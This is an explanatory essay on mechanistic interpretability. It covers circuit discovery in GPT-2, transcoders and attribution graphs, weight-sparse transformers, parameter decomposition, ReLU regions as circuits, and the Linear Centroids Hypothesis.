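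GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much it takes from each token. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' activations with those from prompts that contained three unrelated names, and measured how much the score difference changed. They began with the heads that affected the output directly and worked backwards to the heads that influenced those.

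This left 26 of the 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups by function. The main route through the circuit has three stages. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first one and so detect that the name is repeated. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". The last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

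To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of every head outside it with averages. The circuit's 26 heads preserved 87% of the score difference. Removing only the name movers had a surprisingly small effect because other heads compensated for much of the loss. A small effect from one ablation therefore doesn't prove that a part is unimportant, so researchers also have to test groups of parts.

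The result also depends on what replaces the original activation. Setting an activation to zero can give later layers a value they never normally receive, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Using the average instead keeps the part's typical contribution and removes only what varies with the input. Patching from a matched prompt is even more specific, because the two runs can differ in a single fact. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that seemingly insignificant changes of ablation method can strongly affect measures of faithfulness, so a figure such as 87% applies only to the test that produced it.

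### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An attention head is a large unit that may do several unrelated jobs, and single neurons are often polysemantic. Researchers therefore began to train a second network to find the features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form. For a vector h of activations, the second network computes

z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc)
output = W_dec·z + b_dec

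The function f is a ReLU or something similar, so z has no negative entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and z is often 32 or more times as long as h. Training reduces the error in the output while keeping most entries of z at zero. The thresholded readings in the pentagon example are a small encoder of this kind, with two activations and five features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more or less likely.

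A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, h. The autoencoder can reveal what a layer represents, but not how the next layer uses that representation. A transcoder is instead trained to predict the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) from the MLP's input. An MLP is a block of ordinary neurons that a transformer applies at each token after attention. Attention and MLPs both add their results to the residual stream, a running vector kept for each token throughout the network. Once a transcoder has replaced an MLP, researchers can calculate one feature's effect on another without tracing it through the MLP's own neurons.

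Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Neighbouring layers often strengthen the same feature repeatedly, and a single cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when every layer had its own transcoder. The shorter paths are easier to read, but they can hide real steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", layer-by-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another, an interaction that the cross-layer version left out.

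The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy predictions. Because the replacement often differs from the original model, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt they study.

### Building an attribution graph

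An attribution graph describes how features led to one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the divisors in its normalisation layers and the output of each MLP.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and add back the difference between each true MLP output and its reconstruction. These differences are the error nodes.
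3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every earlier node on every later one.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

Besides the features and error nodes, the graph contains nodes for the tokens of the prompt and for the likely outputs.

The third step makes the effects between features linear. Attention and normalisation are nonlinear only because their weights and divisors depend on the input, and both are now fixed. The transcoder has already replaced the neurons of the MLP. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. The total that reaches a feature t before its threshold is a sum with one term for each earlier node s:

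A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the sum over all linear paths from s to t. Suppose that a_s is 3, that s adds its activation times (1, 2) to the residual stream, and that t weights the stream by (0.5, 0.25). Along a direct path, w is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the edge is 3 × 1 = 3. Now suppose that s belongs to an earlier token, that an attention head passes on 40% of its vector unchanged, and that normalisation then divides by 2. Then w is 0.2 and the edge is 0.6. Halving a_s would halve the edge to 0.3, but only because the calculation holds the 40% and the divisor of 2 fixed. In the real model, changing s could alter both.

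Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains them. With the errors included, the substitute reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on the chosen prompt. The construction guarantees this match even for a poor transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the substitute and the original use the same mechanism.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, each of the last three words of the name has a path to features that promote "DAG", through features that promote that word's initial letter in the right position. Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of each word's features in the original model. This weakened the matching initial-letter features. The features that promote "DA" weakened when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was suppressed,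 as expected from the graph.

Graphs often need intermediate features for the same reason that exclusive-or needs a hidden layer. A feature that directly combined two numbers and fired for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Ameisen and colleagues found that models do addition using intermediate features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

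### What an attribution graph leaves out

The graph cannot explain the attention patterns because the method holds them fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many cases where the interesting part of the computation is in the attention.

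Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so nobody could trace the origin of the model's refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when their suppression explains the answer. Many features are narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features, a problem known as feature splitting.

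Pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, but loses roughly 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore group similar features by hand, which makes the graph readable but adds their own judgement to it.

The predictions are fairly good over short distances. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the substitute model and the original in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses that experiments on the original model must confirm.

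### Training a network with few weights

Another approach is to train a network whose own parts are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a feature over many neurons.

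Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when they fixed every other node at its average activation. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a similarly small unit, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense transformer with the same overall prediction error. Deleting the circuit alone severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

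One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron is active for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's activation to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's activation to the current position, where its sign determines the closing mark. The main components have only 41 edges, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that people could find such circuits by following the weights, without choosing a task first.

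A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one bracket in 10. This implies that the model will close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than preserved performance on the original task, because the circuit correctly implied a failure on inputs that were not used to find it.

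Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. More complex tasks still involve nodes with several meanings. To study existing models, they trained a sparse model together with maps between its activations and those of a dense model. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then also changed which mark the dense model chose. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect, and they describe the work with these maps as preliminary.

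The sparse models have since made it possible to study individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of the weights in dense models.

### Decomposing the weights

A transcoder describes a dense model using a different function, so it does not explain what the model's own weights do. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) set three requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, any one input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. Its method scored the parts by attribution and kept only the highest-scoring ones active (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). The method required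 a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical by using smaller parts and a learned estimate of how much each one matters on a given input.

The smaller parts are called subcomponents. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum

W ≈ Σ_c u_c·v_cᵀ

A subcomponent takes the inner product of its input with v_c and outputs u_c multiplied by the result. If the inner product is zero, removing the subcomponent changes nothing on that input. The sum may contain more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

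*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the method to a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. It also made the test for unimportant parts much stricter. The output has to survive the removal of any combination of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, in whole or in part, rather than just the removal of all of them together. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the two hidden neurons cancel on the input (1, 1), so removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it. A test that only removed them together would call both neurons unimportant. Nobody can try every combination in a large model, so Bushnaq and colleagues trained against random combinations and against ones that an optimiser had selected to do the most damage.

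Training began with 38,912 subcomponents for 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 remained in use afterward, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. Doubling or quadrupling the number available left the number in use about the same, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This suggests that the method avoids feature splitting. It also gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way, though that advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

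The decomposition is far from exact. With all its subcomponents switched on, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 82% of its training. With only those judged to matter on each input, it did about as well as the original had after 12%. An optimiser searching for a harmful combination of subcomponents did moderate damage to the model's predictions in 20 steps and destroyed them in 160.

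The results also challenge the use of attention heads as units. In the model's second layer, one pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing the interaction between the two subcomponents eliminated this attention in every head where it had been strong or moderate. Attributing the behavior only to the head where it is most visible would have missed the other heads involved.

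Bushnaq and colleagues traced circuits made of subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents active, the probability rises to 0.895. These six form two pathways, one that carries the gender of "princess" forward and one that responds to "lost" and favours a pronoun. This short, plausible explanation also holds when "lady" replaces "princess". But when an optimiser searched for the most damaging way to switch the other subcomponents partly or fully back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the right word, but they leave out the parts that stop the model from predicting another one. Pruning against such combinations from the start gave a circuit of 150 subcomponents, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to interpret in full.

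## The case that regions and circuits are one structure

The on/off state of a ReLU neuron matters in both accounts because it determines whether the neuron's connections carry a signal and helps determine which affine map the network applies. In their 2024 work on delayed generalisation, Humayun and colleagues used this overlap to translate regions into circuits.

### From activation patterns to subgraphs

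In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, the matrix of region r is W3·D2·W2·D1·W1. Multiplying this out gives the effect of input j on output i as a sum over paths:

A_r[i, j] = Σ over k and l of W3[i, l]·D2[l]·W2[l, k]·D1[k]·W1[k, j]

Each path runs from the input through neuron k in the first layer and neuron l in the second. It contributes the product of its three weights if both neurons are on, and nothing otherwise. The active neurons and the connections between them therefore form a subgraph that carries out the region's affine map. In the exclusive-or network, the paths from x1 give these slopes:

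| Region | Active paths from x1 to y | Slope of y in x1 |
|---|---|---|
| s below 0.5 | none | 0 |
| s from 0.5 to 1.5 | through h1: 1 × 2 | 2 |
| s above 1.5 | through h1: 1 × 2, and through h2: 1 × (−6) | −4 |

Humayun and colleagues call each such subgraph a circuit and note that the circuits of neighbouring regions differ by only one node. The circuits can differ by more than one node when neurons share a boundary. For example, in the most common type of exclusive-or network that Theiss and colleagues trained, one neuron switches on at s = 1 just as the other switches off.

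If regions and circuits are one structure, local complexity roughly measures how densely distinct circuits are packed around an input. The measure is only rough because local complexity counts region boundaries, and the same number of boundaries can produce different numbers of regions. Ten lines across a plane make 11 regions if they are parallel and 56 if every pair crosses at a different point. Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity near the data falls late in training, and concluded that the number of distinct circuits falls drastically. Their pictures also show region boundaries gathering near the decision boundary, so the fall applies near the data and not across the whole input space.

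### Active subgraphs and explanatory circuits

Researchers who look for circuits usually mean something narrower than an active subgraph. Barez and colleagues use a circuit to describe a mechanism, meaning the organisation of activations and transformations that produces a particular behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise defines a circuit as a subgraph hypothesised to drive a model's behaviour on a task. Identifying an active subgraph requires only a list of the neurons that are on, with no task or hypothesis.

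The active subgraph can therefore include neurons that do nothing useful. For example, the extra neuron relu(x1) would belong to the exclusive-or network's subgraph at (1, 0), even though its output weight is 0. The problem is much worse in a language model, because neurons with smooth activation functions are almost never exactly off and attention heads have no off state. The active subgraph is then nearly the whole model, whereas the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small includes only 26 of the model's 144 heads.

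An active subgraph also omits neurons that affect the output by being off. At (1, 0), the exclusive-or network's subgraph contains only h1. A network with the output y = 2·h1 and no second neuron has the same subgraph there, but it computes "at least one". Only the exclusive-or network has a boundary at s = 1.5, which the region account keeps as a condition on where the rule applies. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues describe a language model circuit in which features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so the model may answer a question because the "can't answer" features are off.

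Conversely, one circuit can span many regions. "At least one, but not both" explains all three regions of the exclusive-or network by showing how their rules depend on the same two neurons. In a network of 1,000 neurons, a circuit that requires ten particular neurons to be on places no condition on the other 990, so it is compatible with up to 2^990 activation patterns. Each image in a standard classifier has its own region, so a circuit for dogs' heads must work across at least as many regions as there are photographs it recognises.

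Counting subgraphs can therefore greatly exaggerate the number of mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same problem with circuits from an automated search. They studied a copying task in which a model reads A B C D and later A B C, and must predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

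The circuits had different edges in different bands, but edges found in one band also helped in the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest, and the researchers could exchange internal activations between bands. The different edges could suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms, but repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. To check their tests, the researchers trained small transformers to use a different component for each of two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could have missed very small advantages and did not cover individual features.

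The nodes in these circuits are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the result is not a direct measurement of Humayun and colleagues' subgraphs of neurons. It still counts against inferring a different mechanism from a different subgraph. The translation specifies exactly which connections carry signals, but it leaves out the grouping that makes a circuit an explanation.

### Attribution graphs as local linear maps

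The attribution graph is a closer match. It describes a language model's computation on one prompt, with the attention patterns and normalisation divisors held fixed. Fixing a ReLU network's masks at an input doesn't change the network's computation within that input's region, because the masks are already constant there. A transformer's attention patterns and normalisation divisors, however, change with every change in the input.

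The product y = x1·x2 shows how a frozen map differs from the ordinary Jacobian. At (2, 3), y is 6. Freezing x1 at 2 gives the linear function 2·x2, which also equals 6 at that point. If x1 then rises to 2.1, the true output rises to 6.3, but the frozen function still gives 6. The Jacobian, (3, 2), correctly predicts the rise, but multiplying it by the input gives 12, so recovering the output takes an offset of −6. The frozen map therefore divides up the output without an offset, while the Jacobian gives the effects of small changes. If x1 is an attention weight and x2 is the information that attention moves, the frozen map attributes the whole output to x2.

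In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) applied this kind of freezing to several families of open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. This produces one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector, with a relative error of about one part in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions accounted for most of each matrix, and many of them decoded to words such as "bridge" and "highway".

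Golden stresses that the matrices hold only at the exact input and change greatly a short distance from it. He adds that this matters less for language models, which only receive the vectors of actual tokens. But matching the output at a single input is a weak test, because for any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix y·xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly, whatever the model does in between. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because he builds them from the model's weights and frozen activations.

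An attribution graph adds intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues calculate its edge weights from a Jacobian with all the nonlinear parts held constant. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used sparse autoencoders and transcoders to make such a graph linear in GPT-2 small.

In Ameisen and colleagues' substitute model for a prompt, only the features' thresholds remain nonlinear. The model is therefore a piecewise-affine network, and the set of active features labels one of its regions. The features' activation function jumps from zero to the full total at the threshold, so the output can be discontinuous at a boundary, but the map inside each region is still affine. The attribution graph divides the active region's affine map into paths, as the path formula does for a ReLU network, so here the circuit diagram and the region's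 rule are two ways of writing the same calculation.

However, the region belongs to the substitute model, which changes with each new prompt because the attention patterns change. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by explaining the attention patterns and adding the explanation to the graph. An attention score multiplies information from the current token by information from an earlier one, so its contributions come from pairs of features. With 100 active features at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs. The extended graph explains more of the model, but it no longer describes a single linear map.

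### Joining graphs into a global account

Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk's formula for a whole network uses indicators to specify where each affine map applies. A collection of attribution graphs supplies many maps without specifying where each one applies. To combine the graphs into an account of the whole network, researchers would need connections that hold across prompts, a rule for when each connection matters, and a way to recognise the same feature or role in different graphs.

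Some connections are already independent of the prompt. When feature i adds to the residual stream and a later feature j reads from it, the direct connection has a fixed strength V_ij, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. But millions of features share the residual stream, so interference can produce large virtual weights between features that are never active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid this interference.

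One remedy is to weight each connection by how the features behave on real text:

score_ij = V_ij · E[a_i·a_j] / E[a_j]

Here a_i and a_j are the activations of the two features, and E is the average over many tokens. If V_ij is 2 but the features are never active together, the score is 0. If V_ij is 0.5 but feature i has an activation of 3 whenever j is active, the score is 1.5. Many more of the top-ranked connections made sense under this score. But a feature that always prevents another from activating is never active at the same time, so this inhibition also gets a score of 0. The score also ignores connections that pass through attention.

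Ameisen and colleagues got better results by restricting the domain to the 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and keeping only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections were then interpretable. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds into features for sums ending in 5. This is a global account of one task, in which the set of problems replaces the missing indicators.

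Matching graphs across prompts requires further choices. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines graphs for several phrasings of one fact by adding up each feature's scores over token positions and then pooling across prompts with a power mean:

pooled score = (average of score^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on the first and 0 on the rest. With ρ = 1/2, their pooled scores are 1 and 0.25, so the recurring feature ranks higher. With ρ = 2, they are 1 and 2, and the order reverses. *Circuit-Diff* uses both settings, the first to favor features that recur across phrasings and the second to favor features that score high on a few. The ranking of features in a combined graph therefore depends on what the researcher wants the graph to represent.

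Automation helps with the labour of reading graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group features by their descriptions. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, it found a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, which made each graph readable but did not join these local accounts. Some evidence suggests that there could be far fewer separate accounts than prompts. Franco, Tassis and Crovella (2026) traced circuits from single runs of a model, without a substitute model, and found that the circuits for different indirect-object prompts fall into families.

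Another approach starts with a shared set of parts and uses only a few of them for each input. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for a set of simple directions in the space of a network's weights. For each input, they measure how the weights affect the difference between the network's output and a reference output, and a few of the directions should be enough to reconstruct that effect. The method recovered the known subnetworks of toy models almost perfectly. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, describe an early alternative to transcoders in which the parts are linear maps. These methods have roughly the form a joined account needs, because they let many local maps share a limited set of parts. Researchers still have to explain why a given input uses some parts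 and not others.

### The Linear Centroids Hypothesis

The most direct attempt to unify the accounts is *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, in which Thomas Walker, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk propose that a network's features are linear directions among its centroids. Circuit researchers also look for linear directions, but among activations. Any component of a network has a centroid at each input, which is the sum of the rows of its Jacobian there. Researchers can therefore apply probes and sparse autoencoders to centroids just as they now do to activations.

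Walker's team object that an activation shows where an input has landed in a layer, but not what the network does with it next. They call a property a feature only if the network extracts it and it also influences the output. A property that the activations contain but the network ignores is a spurious feature. In their Lemma 3.1, they argue that a ReLU network can represent two sets of inputs as distinct features only if the activations of the two sets separate along linear directions at some layer, but that this separation is not sufficient. They are clearly right that it is not sufficient, because a later layer with all its weights at zero would erase any separation.

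The proof of the first half has a gap. Its argument is that some neuron must be active only for inputs from one set, and that this neuron's boundary must therefore separate the sets. In the exclusive-or network, h2 is active at only one of the four binary inputs, (1,1), where the answer is 0. But its boundary doesn't separate the classes, because (0,0) has the same answer and lies on the other side with (1,0) and (0,1). The lemma's conclusion still holds for this network, because 2·h1 − 6·h2 separates the classes. More generally, if a threshold on an affine output separates two sets of inputs, the same affine function separates their activations in the last hidden layer.

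*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues separately that when components communicate through linear interfaces, as those in a transformer largely do, features need activation directions that stay the same across contexts. This requirement makes activation directions less arbitrary than Walker's team suggest, but it doesn't determine which of the many possible directions a model uses.

The exclusive-or network also shows what centroids can add:

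| Input | Answer | Centroid of the hidden layer | Centroid of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (1,1) | 0 | (2, 2) | (−4, −4) |

The whole-network centroids all lie on one line, and a threshold between (0, 0) and (2, 2) separates the two answers. No threshold can do this for the original inputs or for the hidden layer's centroids, where the inputs with answer 1 are in the middle. The whole-network centroids can be separated this way because they include the output weights. Walker's team prove that, for a single layer, if the centroids of successive neighbouring regions lie on a line, the boundaries between those regions are parallel. The alignment of the whole-network centroids fits this result.

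The hypothesis does less well on the most common type of network that Theiss and colleagues trained. One example is y = 1 − relu(s − 1) − relu(1 − s), which also gives the right answer on all four inputs. Its centroid is (1, 1) when s is below 1 and (−1, −1) when s is above 1. But (1,0) and (0,1) lie exactly on the boundary, where the centroid is undefined. Moving them slightly one way gives them the centroid of (0,0), and moving them the other way gives them the centroid of (1,1), although both of those inputs have the opposite answer. Averaging over a small neighbourhood gives roughly (0, 0), which puts the inputs with answer 1 back between the inputs with answer 0. Whether centroids separate the inputs by their exclusive-or answer therefore depends on how the network computes it.

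### Information that centroids lose

A region's rule has a matrix and an offset, and the centroid summarises only the matrix. The function relu(s) − relu(s − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, and is flat on either side. Its output is 0 at s = −1 and 1 at s = 2, but the centroid is (0, 0) for both inputs. The offsets, 0 and 1, distinguish them. Offsets enter the power-diagram description through the radii, which Walker's team leave for future work. Inputs within one region also share a centroid, even when their outputs differ. In the exclusive-or network, inputs with s = 0.6 and s = 1.4 both have the centroid (2, 2), but their outputs are 0.2 and 1.8.

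Summing the rows of the Jacobian can hide a strong effect. If a component outputs x1 and −x1, its Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and its centroid is (0, 0). A later layer that subtracts one output from the other would still depend heavily on x1. Reversing the signs of the second output and of the later weight applied to it leaves the network's function unchanged but moves the centroid to (2, 0). An intermediate centroid therefore depends partly on how the network encodes the component's outputs.

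The centroid also reflects only the component used to calculate it. A centroid computed for one MLP block captures what that block does, but not whether later layers use the result. The team's objection to activations therefore applies to their centroids too, unless the component extends to the network's output.

### The experiments on centroids

The experiment with coloured images meets that condition. Walker's team used ten colours to colour the pictures in FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. They trained five networks at each of six levels of agreement between colour and class. They then trained linear probes to predict the colour, either from the activations entering each network's final classifier or from the centroids of that classifier. The activation probes could recover the colour even when it was random and so useless for the task, whereas the centroid probes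 recovered it only to the extent that it was relevant.

This is good evidence that centroids can discard properties the classifier doesn't use, but weaker evidence that they represent colour when the classifier does use it. When each class has its own colour, a probe can predict the colour from the class alone, so its accuracy would rise with the correlation between colour and class even if the centroids encoded only the class.

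The second experiment compared sparse autoencoders trained on activations with ones trained on centroids, both taken from the last MLP block of DINOv2, a large image model. The images came from ten classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Probes that used the centroid features classified unseen images more accurately, and more of the centroid features were active on those images. The centroid probes were also more accurate on a harder set of ten dog breeds. These results show that the centroid features are useful for classification, but not that DINOv2 computes with them.

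Walker's team also matched each DINOv2 feature to the most similar feature in its successor, DINOv3. The centroid features had close matches, while many activation features reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The team takes the weaker matches as a sign that the activation features are spurious. But cosine similarity compares coordinates, and two models can represent the same property in different coordinates. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes recent evidence that the apparent convergence of representations across models depends crucially on how researchers measure it.

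In the third experiment, Walker's team trained probes on the twelfth layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish likely from unlikely continuations of non-factual text, then tested them on true and false statements. Probes built from the centroids of the layer's MLP transferred better than those built from activations. The team conclude that centroids capture the act of outputting a truthful statement. A simpler possibility is that true statements tend to be more plausible as text, so a probe that detects plausibility well would also do well on this test. Extracting the centroids took 2,329 seconds, compared with 470 for the activations, although the main text gives the extra time as 10 to 15%. That figure is about right for the DINO experiment, where the times were 8.7 and 7.8 seconds.

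The evidence on circuits comes from GPT2-Large. Earlier researchers had patched neurons one at a time and found one in the MLP of layer 31 that promotes the word "an". Walker's team score a neuron by how much altering it changes the centroid, as a fraction of the centroid's length, averaged over nearby points. In the exclusive-or network at (1,1), ablating h2 changes the centroid from (−4, −4) to (2, 2), a score of 1.5, while ablating h1 changes it to (−6, −6), a score of 0.5. The score correctly ranks h2 as more influential there. Close to (1,0), however, h2 is off and scores 0.

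The team used a prompt about picking fruit from a pear tree and then from an apple tree, where the next word should be "an", and sampled 256 points around the last token's vector. The known neuron scored at the 99.8th percentile of its layer, and its rank was stable across neighbourhood sizes. The layer has 5,120 neurons, so about ten score at least as high. Those ten are a useful shortlist, but the score measures a neuron's influence on the MLP's whole map, not its effect on the word "an". Without the earlier work, someone would still have to patch the candidates to find the right one. The experiment covers one neuron on one prompt and traces no connections, so it identifies only a possible node of a circuit.

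## Whether meaning lies in regions or in directions

Researchers who train a probe on centroids or on activations have already chosen where to look for meaning. In 2022, Black and colleagues tried to test that choice by deriving three predictions from the idea that regions carry meaning and checking them on InceptionV1 and GPT-2.

### Why the length of an activation matters

When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations in one hidden layer of InceptionV1, the network's answer changed. For example, it reclassified a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah. The new class was often, but not always, related to the old one. If a direction carried a meaning, and the length of the activation vector only showed how strongly that meaning was present, scaling up the activations should have left the answer unchanged. A purely linear network behaves this way, because every class score grows by the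 same factor.

Scaling an activation can change the direction of a later layer's output because the biases do not scale with it. Suppose an activation a feeds two later neurons, relu(a) and relu(a − 1). When a = 1 they output (1, 0), and when a = 2 they output (2, 1), which points in a different direction. Without biases, relu(c·u) = c·relu(u) for any positive c, so scaling could never switch a neuron on or off, and every region would be a cone with its tip at the origin.

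Black and colleagues accept the objection that no network should be expected to handle activations much larger than those in its training, but point out that the direction account doesn't specify the range of lengths over which a direction keeps its meaning. They propose that region boundaries mark this range. Because neighbouring regions have similar affine maps, they propose a group of nearby regions as the unit of meaning, rather than each region on its own.

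### Clusters of activations and activation patterns

If this is right, a polysemantic direction should pass through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning. To look for such groups, Black and colleagues collected activation vectors and ran a clustering algorithm that finds dense patches of points. Each vector held the activations of all the channels at one image position in InceptionV1, or of all the neurons in an MLP at one token in GPT-2. The researchers looked through the clusters' members and found that most clusters had one meaning, such as a particular kind of animal, DNA sequences, or words for an emotional state.

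They then replaced each vector with its activation pattern and measured the distance between two patterns by counting the neurons whose states differed. The clusters still made sense. One in an early layer of GPT-2 contained "http" and "https", while clusters in later layers contained decimal points, spans of time, and terms for groups of patients in medical trials. This surprised the researchers a little, because an activation pattern contains no magnitudes. But each on or off entry restricts the activation vector to one side of a boundary, so a long pattern confines the vector to a small region and preserves much of the information about magnitude.

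The result hardest to reconcile with the region account came from the same experiments. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of activations using a small number of directions, each with weights that cannot be negative. Black and colleagues extracted 64 such directions from the fourth layer of GPT-2 small and checked which clusters contained the activations most closely aligned with each one. The directions were also largely monosemantic, so most kept the same meaning across the regions they crossed. A similar check on InceptionV1 gave the same result. The researchers concluded that some feature directions stay coherent across all the regions of a layer.

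### Boundaries between classes

They also predicted that region boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, they counted the neurons whose states differed and divided by the distance between the two activation vectors. They divided by distance because activations for images of different classes lie further apart, so more neurons would differ even if the boundaries were equally dense.

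In the trained network, boundaries were less dense within classes than between them (t = −14.7). Because t divides the difference by its sampling error, a value this large makes chance an unlikely explanation even though the difference was small. The researchers started the vertical axis of their chart at 80% to make it visible. The difference was absent in an untrained network, and in the trained one it grew towards the output. Early layers represent lines and curves, which may differ greatly between two pictures of dogs, so it makes sense that fewer of their boundaries would separate classes.

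The measure is biased, but probably against the prediction. The count cannot exceed the number of neurons, and it misses a neuron that switches twice between the two points, so density tends to come out too low for distant pairs, which are more often from different classes. The finding is therefore sound, but it doesn't favour regions over directions. Black and colleagues expected boundaries between classes partly because a network needs thresholds to stop overlapping feature directions from interfering. A network that stored all its features as directions in superposition would need those thresholds too.

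### Scaling through the boundaries

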